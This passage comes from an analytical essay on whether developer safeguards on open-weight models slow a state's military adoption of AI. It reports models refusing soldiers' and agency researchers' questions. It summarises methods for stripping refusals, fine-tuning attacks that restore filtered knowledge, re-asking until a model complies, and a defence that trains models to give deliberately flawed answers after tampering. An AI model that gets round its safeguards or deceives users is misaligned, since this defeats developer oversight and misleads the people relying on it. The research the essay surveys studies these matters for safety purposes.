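| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Without rescaling, the filtered model learns more slowly than the unfiltered one, which is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. Rescaling the filtered model removes this difference on the training examples. Rescaling the unfiltered model instead makes it look more resistant than the filtered one, even though its training data included all the biology. So slow recovery does not show that a model lacks the knowledge.

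Rosati and colleagues go further in their introduction, calling the earlier results "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular set of weights that represents the model. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, and later in the paper they limit their claim to "these runs and budget". The experiment ran for 293 steps, compared with up to 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. On the held-back examples, the rescaled filtered model still finished six points behind the unfiltered one, although that gap could be due to chance because there were only three runs and their results varied considerably. The mathematics is also exact only for the simplest form of training, and other forms need their own analysis.

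They also describe their result as a limit on what can be guaranteed, and accept that filtering or unlearning may still slow an attack. A developer who claims that either method does so must show it for the attacks in question, including against the fastest equivalent version of the model.

Another part of the case for filtering still holds, because the attacker in these experiments already has the forbidden material and only has to train on it. The cheap methods of removing refusals don't supply that material, so they would not restore what a filter had left out.

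### Wrong answers after tampering

In *Fool's Gold* (2026), Mark Russinovich of Microsoft instead assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals. He trains a model to behave normally until that happens and to give false answers to hazardous questions afterwards. A false answer should read just like a real one but contain a critical error, such as a wrong quantity or temperature. The attacker may still get some correct answers but can't easily tell which they are, and acting on a wrong one could waste a lot of time and materials.

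The training software simulates the removal of refusals and rewards false answers in that condition, so that the model learns to give them when someone has tampered with it. Further training keeps the unaltered model's refusals and ordinary abilities close to what they were. Russinovich first tested the idea with a harmless marker phrase. A model trained under simulated attack produced the phrase in 0.55 percent of its responses before a real attack and 99.98 percent afterwards. For a model that learned the phrase through ordinary training, the rate fell from 78 percent to 0.14 percent.

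The main test used questions about chemical and biological hazards on eight models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Seven met the study's criteria for success. After refusal removal, 51 to 90 percent of these seven models' answers contained what the study's judge considered a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defence. At least one undefended model therefore already gave fatally flawed answers at least 24 percent of the time.

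The defence weakens when the attacker can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. With 64 attempts per question, an attacker could reconstruct a fully usable procedure from one 14-billion-parameter model for 8.3 percent of the questions. Attackers could recover considerably more from some of the other models. When the attacker could also check whether each proposed detail was correct, the figure for the 14-billion-parameter model rose to 41.7 percent.

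Russinovich makes no claim about attackers who have their own source of correct information, which is a serious limitation when the attacker is a state. A state with weapons chemists could find the errors by having them review the answers or by testing the answers in a laboratory, though this would take time. The defence also fails if an undefended copy of the same model is already public, so it can't protect models that developers have already released. A false answer might itself describe something dangerous, and Russinovich says that safe deployment would require closer supervision of the false content than the study achieved.

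### Blocking later learning

A developer might try to stop an attacker from teaching a filtered model what it missed by making the model bad at learning that subject. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Fine-tuning depends on gradients, which indicate how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. When a weight's gradient is close to zero, training hardly changes that weight. The researchers want the gradients to be zero, but only when the model is trained on the forbidden subject.

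Li and colleagues briefly train a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden material and note which internal units respond most. They then train the original model so that those units sit in a range where they barely react to further training. This acts directly on how the model learns, which Rosati and colleagues say any real guarantee must take into account. Li and colleagues support their method with experiments but don't offer a guarantee.

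One set of experiments used facts about invented authors that the models had never seen. The developer's sample and the attacker's training data covered the same authors but different facts. Each model's score was its best result at reproducing the attacker's facts while keeping at least 90 percent of its general usefulness. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the defence lowered this score from 50 to 28, while the best rival method lowered it to 31. For the largest model, a Qwen with 9 billion parameters, the defence barely changed the score, from 98.5 to 98.4.

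The defence did better on the same Qwen model when the developer knew exactly which facts the attacker would use. Halfway through the attack, the defended model scored 45 and the undefended one 91. But the defended model's highest score during the attack was still 96, so the defence only delayed the learning. A real developer would not have the attacker's data.

The other experiments tested whether an attacker could restore hazardous knowledge to a 7-billion-parameter model. After 125 steps of hostile training, the defended model answered 34.1 percent of biology questions correctly, compared with 65.4 percent without a defence. In cybersecurity, the figures were 30.2 and 43.8 percent. The best older methods did almost as well, holding the scores to 34.8 percent in biology and 31.1 percent in cybersecurity.

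The attack also stopped after 150 steps, fewer than the several hundred that the best earlier defences survived in independent tests. The 34.8 percent in biology came from RMU, an older unlearning method. Russinovich decided against unlearning because attackers can recover what such methods remove. RMU did nearly as well as the new method despite this weakness, so the test was probably too short to show which of them would withstand a longer attack.

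### How durable is durable enough against a state?

A defence that forced attackers to train for more steps would not deter a state. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost $340 at the $10 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. An attack that needed a hundred times as many steps would cost $34,000. A trillion-parameter model is about 145 times the size of the one they attacked, so running the original attack on it would cost roughly $50,000 if cost rose in proportion to size. These are rough estimates, but each is a small sum for a state.

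O'Brien and colleagues accept this point. They write that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. The dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests in other fields, cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get substantial expert help. Truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble than their fairly harmless substitute. But they also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the result of training on it.

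The need for experts could be enough to stop a hobbyist. Among states, a filter gives the most protection against those that know the least about the subject. A government with an established biodefence or weapons laboratory already employs people who could select or write the material, and it may hold unpublished results that no developer could have filtered. A government without such people would have to recruit them, which may take time even if it has the money.

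States that lack the expertise to write the material needed to retrain a filtered model have the most to gain from it. A government whose scientists can write that material already has the knowledge that the filter removed. Retraining might help it work faster or share scarce expertise among more staff, but wouldn't give it a weapon design that it lacked.

A state could also skip retraining and give the filtered model a library of technical documents. O'Brien and colleagues think the model would then add little, because people could search the documents themselves. How much it would add may depend on whether a model that never learned a subject can use the literature as well as one that did. Human experts find answers in technical sources more effectively than novices, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

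## What does a stripped model still lack for military use?

Removing refusals only stops a model from declining requests. It doesn't add to the model's knowledge or give the state secret data, sensors, weapons or staff who know when to distrust the output. The strong reading of premise 2, that a model that answers every question is already a military capability or close to one, leaves these out. How much a military needs them depends on the job.

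### How often models refuse soldiers

EdgeRunner AI is an American company that builds language models for the armed forces, and refusals are a nuisance to its customers. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, its researchers FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models and three of the company's own. US Army veterans wrote the questions without help from AI, and the main writer had spent 20 years in Special Forces. The researchers aimed for questions that soldiers often ask and that a model would probably refuse, so the results overstate how often a model would refuse ordinary military requests.

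Among the public models, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered the fewest questions, 1.5 percent, and DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, answered the most, 66.7 percent. Most of the remaining responses were evasive, giving only generalities or changing the subject. The table shows the results for some of the open models and for EdgeRunner's own.

| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
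| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.4% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.9% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.3% | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (gpt-oss-20b with military training) | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B after refusal removal | 69.5% | 29.0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (Mistral Small 3.2 with military training) | 63.7% | 33.8% |

EdgeRunner had already trained its 20B model on military material, but this did not change how often the model answered. Removing refusals raised the answer rate from 3.0 to 69.5 percent. The model's scores on ten other military tests fell by an average of 2 percent of their original values.

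A military could have got nearly the same answer rate by using DeepSeek R1 unmodified. For a state that can choose among open models, how often the model refuses depends partly on which one it picks. This weakens the case for developer safeguards, but it is also a problem for the strong reading of premise 2. If refusal were the last obstacle, R1 would have been most of the way to a military system when DeepSeek released it.

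Removing the remaining refusals lowered the model's military test scores more. A version that answered 88 percent of the questions lost 7 percent on the military tests, and one that answered 93 percent lost 14 percent. The 93 percent version lost 4 percent on cyber questions, 9 percent on logistics and 24 percent on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft. Heavier editing reduced both the answer rate and the test scores, and the most heavily edited version answered only 83 percent of the questions and lost 34 percent on the tests.

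FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that refusal removal is a stopgap. They consider the losses that come with very high answer rates unacceptable, and argue that a military model needs its own complete post-training, without the safety data that teaches models to refuse soldiers. Their employer does this sort of work, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They keep the military tests private for security reasons, so outsiders can't easily check the losses. They tried only one removal method on one military model, and a better method might cause smaller losses.

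The study counted a question as answered whether or not the answer was right, so its answer rates don't measure accuracy. It also used a second set of 1,047 questions written by a language model. Many of these use invented terms or leave out essential details, so nobody could answer them properly. The EdgeRunner model with its refusals removed still answered 76 percent of the set and never flagged missing information. DeepSeek R1 answered 67 percent and flagged missing information in 1.6 percent of cases. The study doesn't report how many of the questions were unanswerable, but a staff officer who relied on either model would clearly get some confident answers that had no basis.

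### What conversion costs

Hickey lists four things that make it costly to convert a civilian model to military use:

- research and development for the particular military application
- combining the model with military hardware
- testing it in a military setting
- making it work with the defence systems already in place

Hickey also mentions training people in new ways of working. Removing refusals doesn't directly reduce any of these costs, although a model that refuses half the test questions would be inconvenient to develop with.

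Hickey suggests measuring how much civilian progress carries over to military use by dividing the percentage improvement in military capability by the percentage improvement in civilian capability that produced it. The ratio is close to 1 when nearly everything transfers. In July 2024, Hickey judged that it was low because models were not reliable enough for many military settings, small civilian improvements didn't justify the expense of testing and retraining, and the companies making the advances were designing for civilian customers. Fairchild Semiconductor, by contrast, once got up to 95 percent of its revenue from the military or NASA, so it had a strong incentive to design for them.

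Hickey gives no measured value for the ratio, and it may well be higher now because models have improved a great deal since 2024. The list of costs is now more reliable than the judgement about their size.

Conversion costs also affect what other states can see. Hickey takes the idea of distinguishability from Vaynman and Volpe (2023), who pair it with a second property, integration. A technology is highly integrated if civilian and military organizations both use it widely and build it deeply into what they do, as they do with drones. A state that allows inspections of such a technology risks revealing military weaknesses. If the technology's military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more to reach a conclusion, which increases that risk. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider technologies that are both highly integrated and hard to distinguish the hardest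 to monitor, and Hickey thinks general-purpose AI models tend to have both properties.

But a slow conversion gives outsiders longer to notice it. Dasdan's argument that civilian and military AI are inseparable is about models, training methods and general hardware, where outsiders may find little. But Hickey's four costs come mostly from the purchases, trials and deployments that surround a model. The amount of this activity varies widely between military uses, and some need hardly any.

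### Teaching a model about defence

The first of Hickey's costs, research for the application, can be small. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) describe the whole process of adapting an open-weight model to defence. They work at two South Korean universities and at Hanwha Systems, a defence company that supplied 96 percent of the funding.

The researchers first collected 8,119 public documents, mostly American military doctrine and manuals, and about 89,000 news items from military and government websites. After they removed duplicates and poor material, about 107 million tokens of doctrine remained. They then used an open-weight Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to generate 255,000 questions with answers from the doctrine and the news. They also had it generate flawed alternatives to some of the answers, producing 19,000 pairs of a better and a worse response.

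The researchers adapted a smaller Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. They first continued its pre-training on the doctrine, then trained it on the questions and answers, and finally trained it to prefer the better response in each pair. At each stage they mixed in general material to preserve its other skills, and its average score on general tests was slightly higher afterwards.

The three stages took about 166 GPU-hours on two or three processors. At the $10 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, that is $1,660, excluding salaries, failed attempts and the computing needed to write the questions. Accuracy on 973 multiple-choice questions about defence rose from 72 to 86 percent. The average score on 2,638 written-answer questions rose from 56 to 65 out of 100.

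The test probably overstates the adapted model's ability somewhat. Park and colleagues kept the test's source passages out of the training data, but the test questions came from the same collections as that data and began in the same question-writing process. The researchers also tried an easier method, giving the standard 8-billion-parameter Qwen a searchable library of the documents without further training. This achieved part of the adapted model's gain, raising the multiple-choice score from 77 to 81 percent, but answering took about 4 seconds per question instead of 0.4.

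A state can teach a small model an army's vocabulary and published procedures for very little money. It would still have to repeat the training with its own doctrine, because Park and colleagues used public, English-language and mostly American sources. This is easier for a state than for anyone else, since its defence ministry already has its secret manuals. But a model trained on those manuals would still be some way from fit for operations, and Park and colleagues do not intend their model for real missions or for making decisions on its own.

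They started from the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, which has not had the post-training in which developers normally teach a model to refuse. Where a developer publishes a base version, a state can skip refusal removal and decide for itself what the finished model should refuse to do. This is close to what EdgeRunner's researchers recommend, and it makes the original developer's safety training almost irrelevant for a state that plans to retrain the model anyway.

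### Who has adapted open models

Some military organizations and their suppliers have already built on open-weight models developed by others. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei et al., 2025) briefly describes two cases, one American and one Chinese, both built on Meta's Llama.

Scale AI, an American company, trained Defense Llama on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. The model answers questions about defence in the style of the US intelligence community and runs only in an environment that the US government controls. The Chinese model, ChatBIT, has been used for open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information) and for simplifying military communication.

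| Model | Adapted from | Adapted by | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Llama | Meta's Llama | Scale AI, US | Questions about doctrine, law and policy | Bondarenko and colleagues |
| ChatBIT | Meta's Llama | Chinese developers | Open-source intelligence and military communication | Bondarenko and colleagues |
| EdgeRunner 20B | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | EdgeRunner AI, US | Answering soldiers' questions | FitzGerald and colleagues |
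| EdgeRunner Medium | Mistral Small 3.2 | EdgeRunner AI, US | Answering soldiers' questions | FitzGerald and colleagues |
| Salute-LLM | Alibaba's Qwen3-8B | Korean universities and Hanwha Systems | Research on defence knowledge | Park and colleagues |

Critics of open release worry about cases like ChatBIT, in which Chinese developers adapted an American company's model for military work. But every model in the table needed further training, and the stated purposes all involve handling text. Bondarenko and colleagues don't report what Defense Llama or ChatBIT cost, how long the work took or how well either model performs, so the two cases show that developers do adapt open models for military use, but not how hard it was.

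FitzGerald and colleagues note that developers usually keep military models closed, so this list is surely incomplete. Official interest also extends well beyond these five models. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up in 2023, identified more than 180 possible uses for generative AI in defence, and the Pentagon then created a unit to develop some of them. According to Bondarenko and colleagues, the US Air Force already uses language models in wargames and to summarize documents.

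### Three uses compared

The remaining work differs too much between uses for an average to mean much, so the table applies Hickey's four costs to three uses separately. The entries are rough judgements, and the evidence for them follows.

| Cost | Staff and intelligence work | Cyber operations | Weapons control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research for the task | Little, for summaries and drafts | Fitting the model to the unit's targets and methods | Navigation, sensing and fast decisions |
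| Hardware | Secure servers | Secure servers and network infrastructure | Sensors, vehicles, weapons and onboard computers |
| Testing | Staff check each product | Trials on replicas of real systems | Field trials under realistic conditions |
| Fit with existing systems | Document stores and classified networks | The unit's existing software | Command systems and the weapon's own controls |

**Staff and intelligence work** comes closest to the strong reading. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot what language models could do for a military, assessed its suggestions, and tried some of them. Copilot had no special military training, but it summarized a handbook and a mission report well and could adapt the results to different lengths and formats. They conclude that armed forces could directly use language models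 for summarizing and drafting.

They were more doubtful about the more ambitious suggestions. Delays make the models unsuitable for following a fast-moving situation, so they are better suited to long-term analysis. Using them for logistics would require links to other software, and it is unclear what a language model would add to the inventory systems militaries already have. Copilot also gave different answers to the same questions on different days for no apparent reason, and a human has to check what it writes.

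Johansson and Riihonen worried most about security, because using a commercial cloud service means sending military information to someone else's computers. Open weights largely solve this problem, because a defence ministry can run the model on its own isolated network. For work like summarizing maintenance reports, which few models refuse to do, this security may matter more to a state than the removal of refusals.

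**Cyber operations** need more preparation, but much less hardware than a weapon, because the model's output is software or advice about software, which a unit can deliver over a network. Removing refusals also seems to do little damage to the model's cyber ability. In the EdgeRunner version that answered 93 percent of questions, performance fell less on cyber questions than on any of the other nine military tests. Refusals may not be much of an obstacle anyway, since government evaluators saw Kimi K3 try to develop exploits with its safety training intact.

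Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it competent. In the experiment that Young cites, it barely improved performance on a security task. Attacking a particular defended network also requires access to it, knowledge of how its owner has set it up, and people who can judge what the attack will do. States with established cyber units have such people. Outsiders would struggle to see this preparation. Hickey points out that a state can enter a network for defensive reasons and later use the same access for an attack, and that victims often can't tell who was responsible.

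The strong reading fails most clearly on **weapons control**. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 tactical situations drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised, and asked each model to recommend a course of action. (This is not the Li and Wang team behind the learning-blocking defence described earlier.) Three language models, in some cases ones that were also being tested, then scored the recommendations against checklists written by experts in military law.

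Even without refusal removal, the large open models rarely refused the tactical planning scenarios. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 4.4 percent of them, a large Qwen model 2.9 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 5.1 percent, so removing refusals would have added few answers. Maverick had refused more than half of the veterans' questions, which shows how much refusal rates depend on what people ask.

Decision quality was a bigger problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 in open or desert terrain and 0.64 in cities. It scored 0.60 when one side outnumbered or outgunned the other by more than three to one, as happened in just over half of the scenarios. The models sometimes recommended withdrawing too early or launching attacks that could not have succeeded. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information from the scenarios or added contradictory reports.

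Li and colleagues also tested three small models, with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, on a gaming laptop as a stand-in for a computer in the field. The models took 27 to 31 seconds on average to reach a decision, against a limit of 5 seconds. Compressing them cut this to between 17 and 20 seconds, which was still too slow in more than 85 percent of scenarios. Compression also made their decisions worse, reducing the share of recommendations that complied with the law of war from between 31 and 39 percent to between 8 and 15 percent.

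That last result would not in itself deter a state that ignores the law of war. But Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models failing to identify that a legal limit applied. The small models often authorized strikes on hospitals without any sign of having identified the hospitals as protected. Even a commander with no scruples might hesitate to trust a system that misses so much about its targets.

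A determined military might do better than these results suggest, because it could use a more powerful computer than a gaming laptop, train the model for the task, or accept slower decisions. But WARBENCH tested only written recommendations, and a model in a real weapon might also have to read sensors and steer. Hickey expects drones to use different kinds of models, because they mainly need to navigate and react quickly, and a small aircraft can't carry much computing power.

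### If the model does the conversion work

A defender of the strong reading can accept all this and reply that the remaining work is shrinking. On this view, today's models are general enough to do many military tasks without adaptation, and agentic models, which use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, could do much of the adaptation still needed. The problem described in studies of small models would then soon disappear.

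SALUTE provides some of the best evidence that general ability can make up for a lack of specialized training. OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers had not trained for defence, answered 92 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, six points more than the model they had adapted for defence. GPT-5 also helped to select the questions, which may have favoured it. WARBENCH also supports this. In cities, the large open models scored between 0.59 and 0.64 for decision quality and the small ones between 0.11 and 0.16, although none had been trained for the test. Li and colleagues also found that models broke the law of war less often when they reasoned through the problem first, which newer models increasingly do by default.

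Models already do some of the conversion work. A language model wrote the 255,000 questions and answers for SALUTE, chose what kind of question each passage could support, and rated samples of the source material for quality. If each question and answer took a person five minutes, the writing alone would have taken about ten working years. An agent that can write and test software could presumably also do much of the work of connecting a model to a ministry's document stores or to the programs a cyber unit uses.

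Hickey argued in 2024 that the more general a model is, the less it costs to adapt it from one field to another, and that more civilian progress should carry over to the military as testing and reliability problems ease.

The reply is persuasive for work that consists of text and software. GPT-5 is a closed model, but the best open models have recently trailed closed ones by less than a year, so a state that relies on open weights would not have to wait long for similar abilities. Such a state may soon be able to use a stripped model for staff work with almost no further conversion.

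The remaining work shrinks as models become more capable, and cheap refusal removal contributes only by making that capability available for tasks the developer wanted to block. If a very capable agent refused to write targeting software, its refusal would be an obstacle, and removing it would help a state much more than removing the refusals of a 2024 chatbot. The strong reading could therefore become more accurate over time even if refusal removal never gets cheaper.

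For weapons, an agent can write control software and run simulations, but somebody still has to obtain the drones, fit the computers, fly the trials and train the crews. How much of this work remains depends more on the state than on the model, because a state with a modern drone force already has most of the equipment and people.

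## How much time do developer safeguards add to a state's breakout?

Step 4 of the argument holds that developer safeguards add almost nothing to a state's breakout time. For a model whose weights are already public, breakout time, counted from the state's decision, is a simple sum:

*breakout time = removal + adaptation + testing and fielding*

Removal is the time a state spends undoing the safety training. Adaptation is the time spent fitting the model to a military task, and testing and fielding is the time from the first trials to actual use.

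### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented, because nobody has published measured values for all three terms. The slow use could be a system that helps control a weapon and needs a year of trials. The fast use could be a cyber operation by a unit that already has its targets, staff and network access.

| Invented case | Removal | Adaptation | Testing and fielding | Total | Removal's share |
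|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow use, today's refusals | 1 day | 90 days | 365 days | 456 days | 0.2% |
| Slow use, durable safeguards | 30 days | 90 days | 365 days | 485 days | 6% |
| Fast cyber use, today's refusals | 1 day | 14 days | 30 days | 45 days | 2% |
| Fast cyber use, durable safeguards | 30 days | 14 days | 30 days | 74 days | 41% |

Thirty days is a high estimate of the delay that safeguards add if the state already has the training material, because the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took less than a day.

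Durable safeguards add 29 days in both cases, which is a much larger share of the cyber operation only because the rest of the job is shorter. The value of the delay to a defender depends on what somebody can do in that time. A weapons programme that takes more than a year could easily run a month late anyway. In a cyber operation, a month might be long enough for a software company to fix the flaw the attacker meant to use.

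A recent test shows that a month's delay can matter. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organization Epoch AI, summarizes a report from 29 October 2026 on security fixes for the Firefox browser. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. If safeguards delayed a state by 30 days, many such fixes would probably reach users first. But the delay would help only once per model, because a state that has removed a model's refusals can use the modified model against every later fix.

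Safeguards may add no time to this kind of work, because some models don't refuse it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, gave GLM-5.3's predecessor ten multi-step tasks in developing software exploits, and the model never refused, even with its safety training intact (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a cyber task, but testers got round this by asking again a few times (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

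Two Z.ai models also provide a little evidence on how long adaptation takes. The company released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the two share a base model and that every gain came from post-training. So an experienced developer could produce a noticeably better model in about two months without repeating the pre-training, though the work may have taken somewhat longer if Z.ai started before June. A defence ministry might be slower, but it might also need much less than a general improvement. The SALUTE team's training runs took only a few days of computing.

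### Work done in parallel

The sum assumes that each task starts when the previous one ends. A state in a hurry wouldn't work that way. If one team removes the refusals while another prepares the military data and software, the two tasks together take only as long as the slower one:

*breakout time = the longer of removal and adaptation + testing and fielding*

In the slow case, the 30 days of removal then fit within the 90 days of adaptation, so the total is 455 days, the same as if the model had never refused anything. In the fast case, removal takes longer than the 14 days of adaptation, so the safeguards add 16 days, raising the total from 44 to 60. The unit could avoid even that delay by using another model to prepare its operation in the meantime. US analysts assumed the same kind of overlap for Iran in 2015.

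A state can also choose when to remove the refusals. EdgeRunner trained its 20B model on military material first and removed them afterwards. Late removal can change how a model behaves, as it did in Fafuła's stock market experiment, and a careful military would then have to repeat some of its tests. This is a reason to remove the refusals early, which costs a state almost nothing.

A state can also remove safety training before it decides on military use. If a defence laboratory routinely strips each major open model, or keeps a copy that somebody else has stripped, removal adds no time after the decision. Adaptation and much of the testing can also be done in advance, but they cost far more to do when they may not be needed.

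### Waiting for an open model

So far the capability has been in a model that anyone can download. When only closed models have it, a state that can't get access to one has to wait for an open model to catch up:

*breakout time = wait + removal + adaptation + testing and fielding*

Researchers estimate the wait for an open model to match closed ones by finding when a closed model first scored as high as the open one. For example, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number, and the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.5 and came out the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. The scores have wide margins of error. Kimi K2.6's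 could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, and that of GPT-5.5, then among the strongest closed models, from 155 to 166.

UK AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cyber capability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

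A third group of estimates covers only GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found it 3.4 months behind on a different index.

| Published | What the estimate covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
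| June 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The tests differ, so a trend is hard to identify from these figures. UK AISI found that the cyber lag was shrinking, but Epoch's newer figure is at the top of UK AISI's range. A planner's assumption of a four-to-seven-month lag would be consistent with nearly all the figures.

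Waiting for a new open model takes much longer than removing its safeguards. If the wait is four months, or about 120 days, the invented cyber operation takes 165 days, and removal takes one of those days, or 0.6 percent. Even if removal took 30 days, it would be only 15 percent of the new total. A state can also use the wait to adapt and test an older open model and then swap in the new one, which would shorten the work left after the wait.

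All these estimates describe past waits, and the next may be longer. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The first open attempt, Kimi K3, fell well short. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 browser flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

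### Safeguards on closed models

Developer safeguards cause part of the wait. If a closed developer neither screened requests nor banned accounts, a foreign military could sign up through a front company and start work on the day of release. Screening and bans run on the developer's own servers, and to the extent that they hold, they could delay the state by several months. Step 4 is about right for safety training in published weights, but it is much less convincing for these server-side measures, which are also developer safeguards.

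Some states would wait anyway, because they want to keep military data on their own computers. A state might also steal the weights or copy the model by training another one on its outputs.

Server-side safeguards may even slow the progress of open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses an allegation by Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so copied outputs would contain little of it. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and poorly on exploits.

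The explanation is plausible, but it rests on an unproven allegation and one model, and the lag figures are inconclusive. Epoch estimates a longer lag on cyber than in general, which fits the explanation, but CAISI estimates a shorter lag on cyber for GLM-5.2. Open models also trail by about seven months on furniture assembly, which presumably no filter blocks, so lags can differ between skills without safeguards causing the difference.

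### A state that hosts leading developers

The United States government can buy the best closed models directly and ask for versions that refuse less, so it doesn't have to wait for an open model. Negotiations can delay it, and in 2026 a negotiation between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, went very badly.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that talks over a $200 million contract failed early in the year because Anthropic was reluctant to let the department use Claude "for all lawful purposes". *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to deploy autonomous weapons, and that the government rejected any restrictions.

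The government did more than end the talks. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind these measures as "slim". But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law.

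The model's own refusals played a part in the second case. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the government produced evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. A state with a willing supplier can have that supplier fix the refusals it trained into the model.

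The company's terms of use were more of an obstacle, since the two sides never agreed on them, but they may not have delayed the military much. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even the ruling in Anthropic's favour left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another provider. When one company refuses, the delay is the time it takes to switch to a rival that agrees, and a country with several leading developers can usually find one. The government would have to fall back on open weights only if they all refused.

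The switch took time. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products eight months after the designation. Those eight months are a poor measure of lost capability, because the department was presumably still using Claude for some of that time and could bring in other models in the meantime.

The dispute may also make suppliers less likely to refuse in future. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the appeals court's ruling allows the department to treat a supplier's limits on deployment as a supply chain risk even if the supplier has no hostile intent. A company that sets such limits now risks losing its business with defence contractors as well as its contract with the department. The ruling might not last, though. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case,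 and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

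### States with weaker developers, or none

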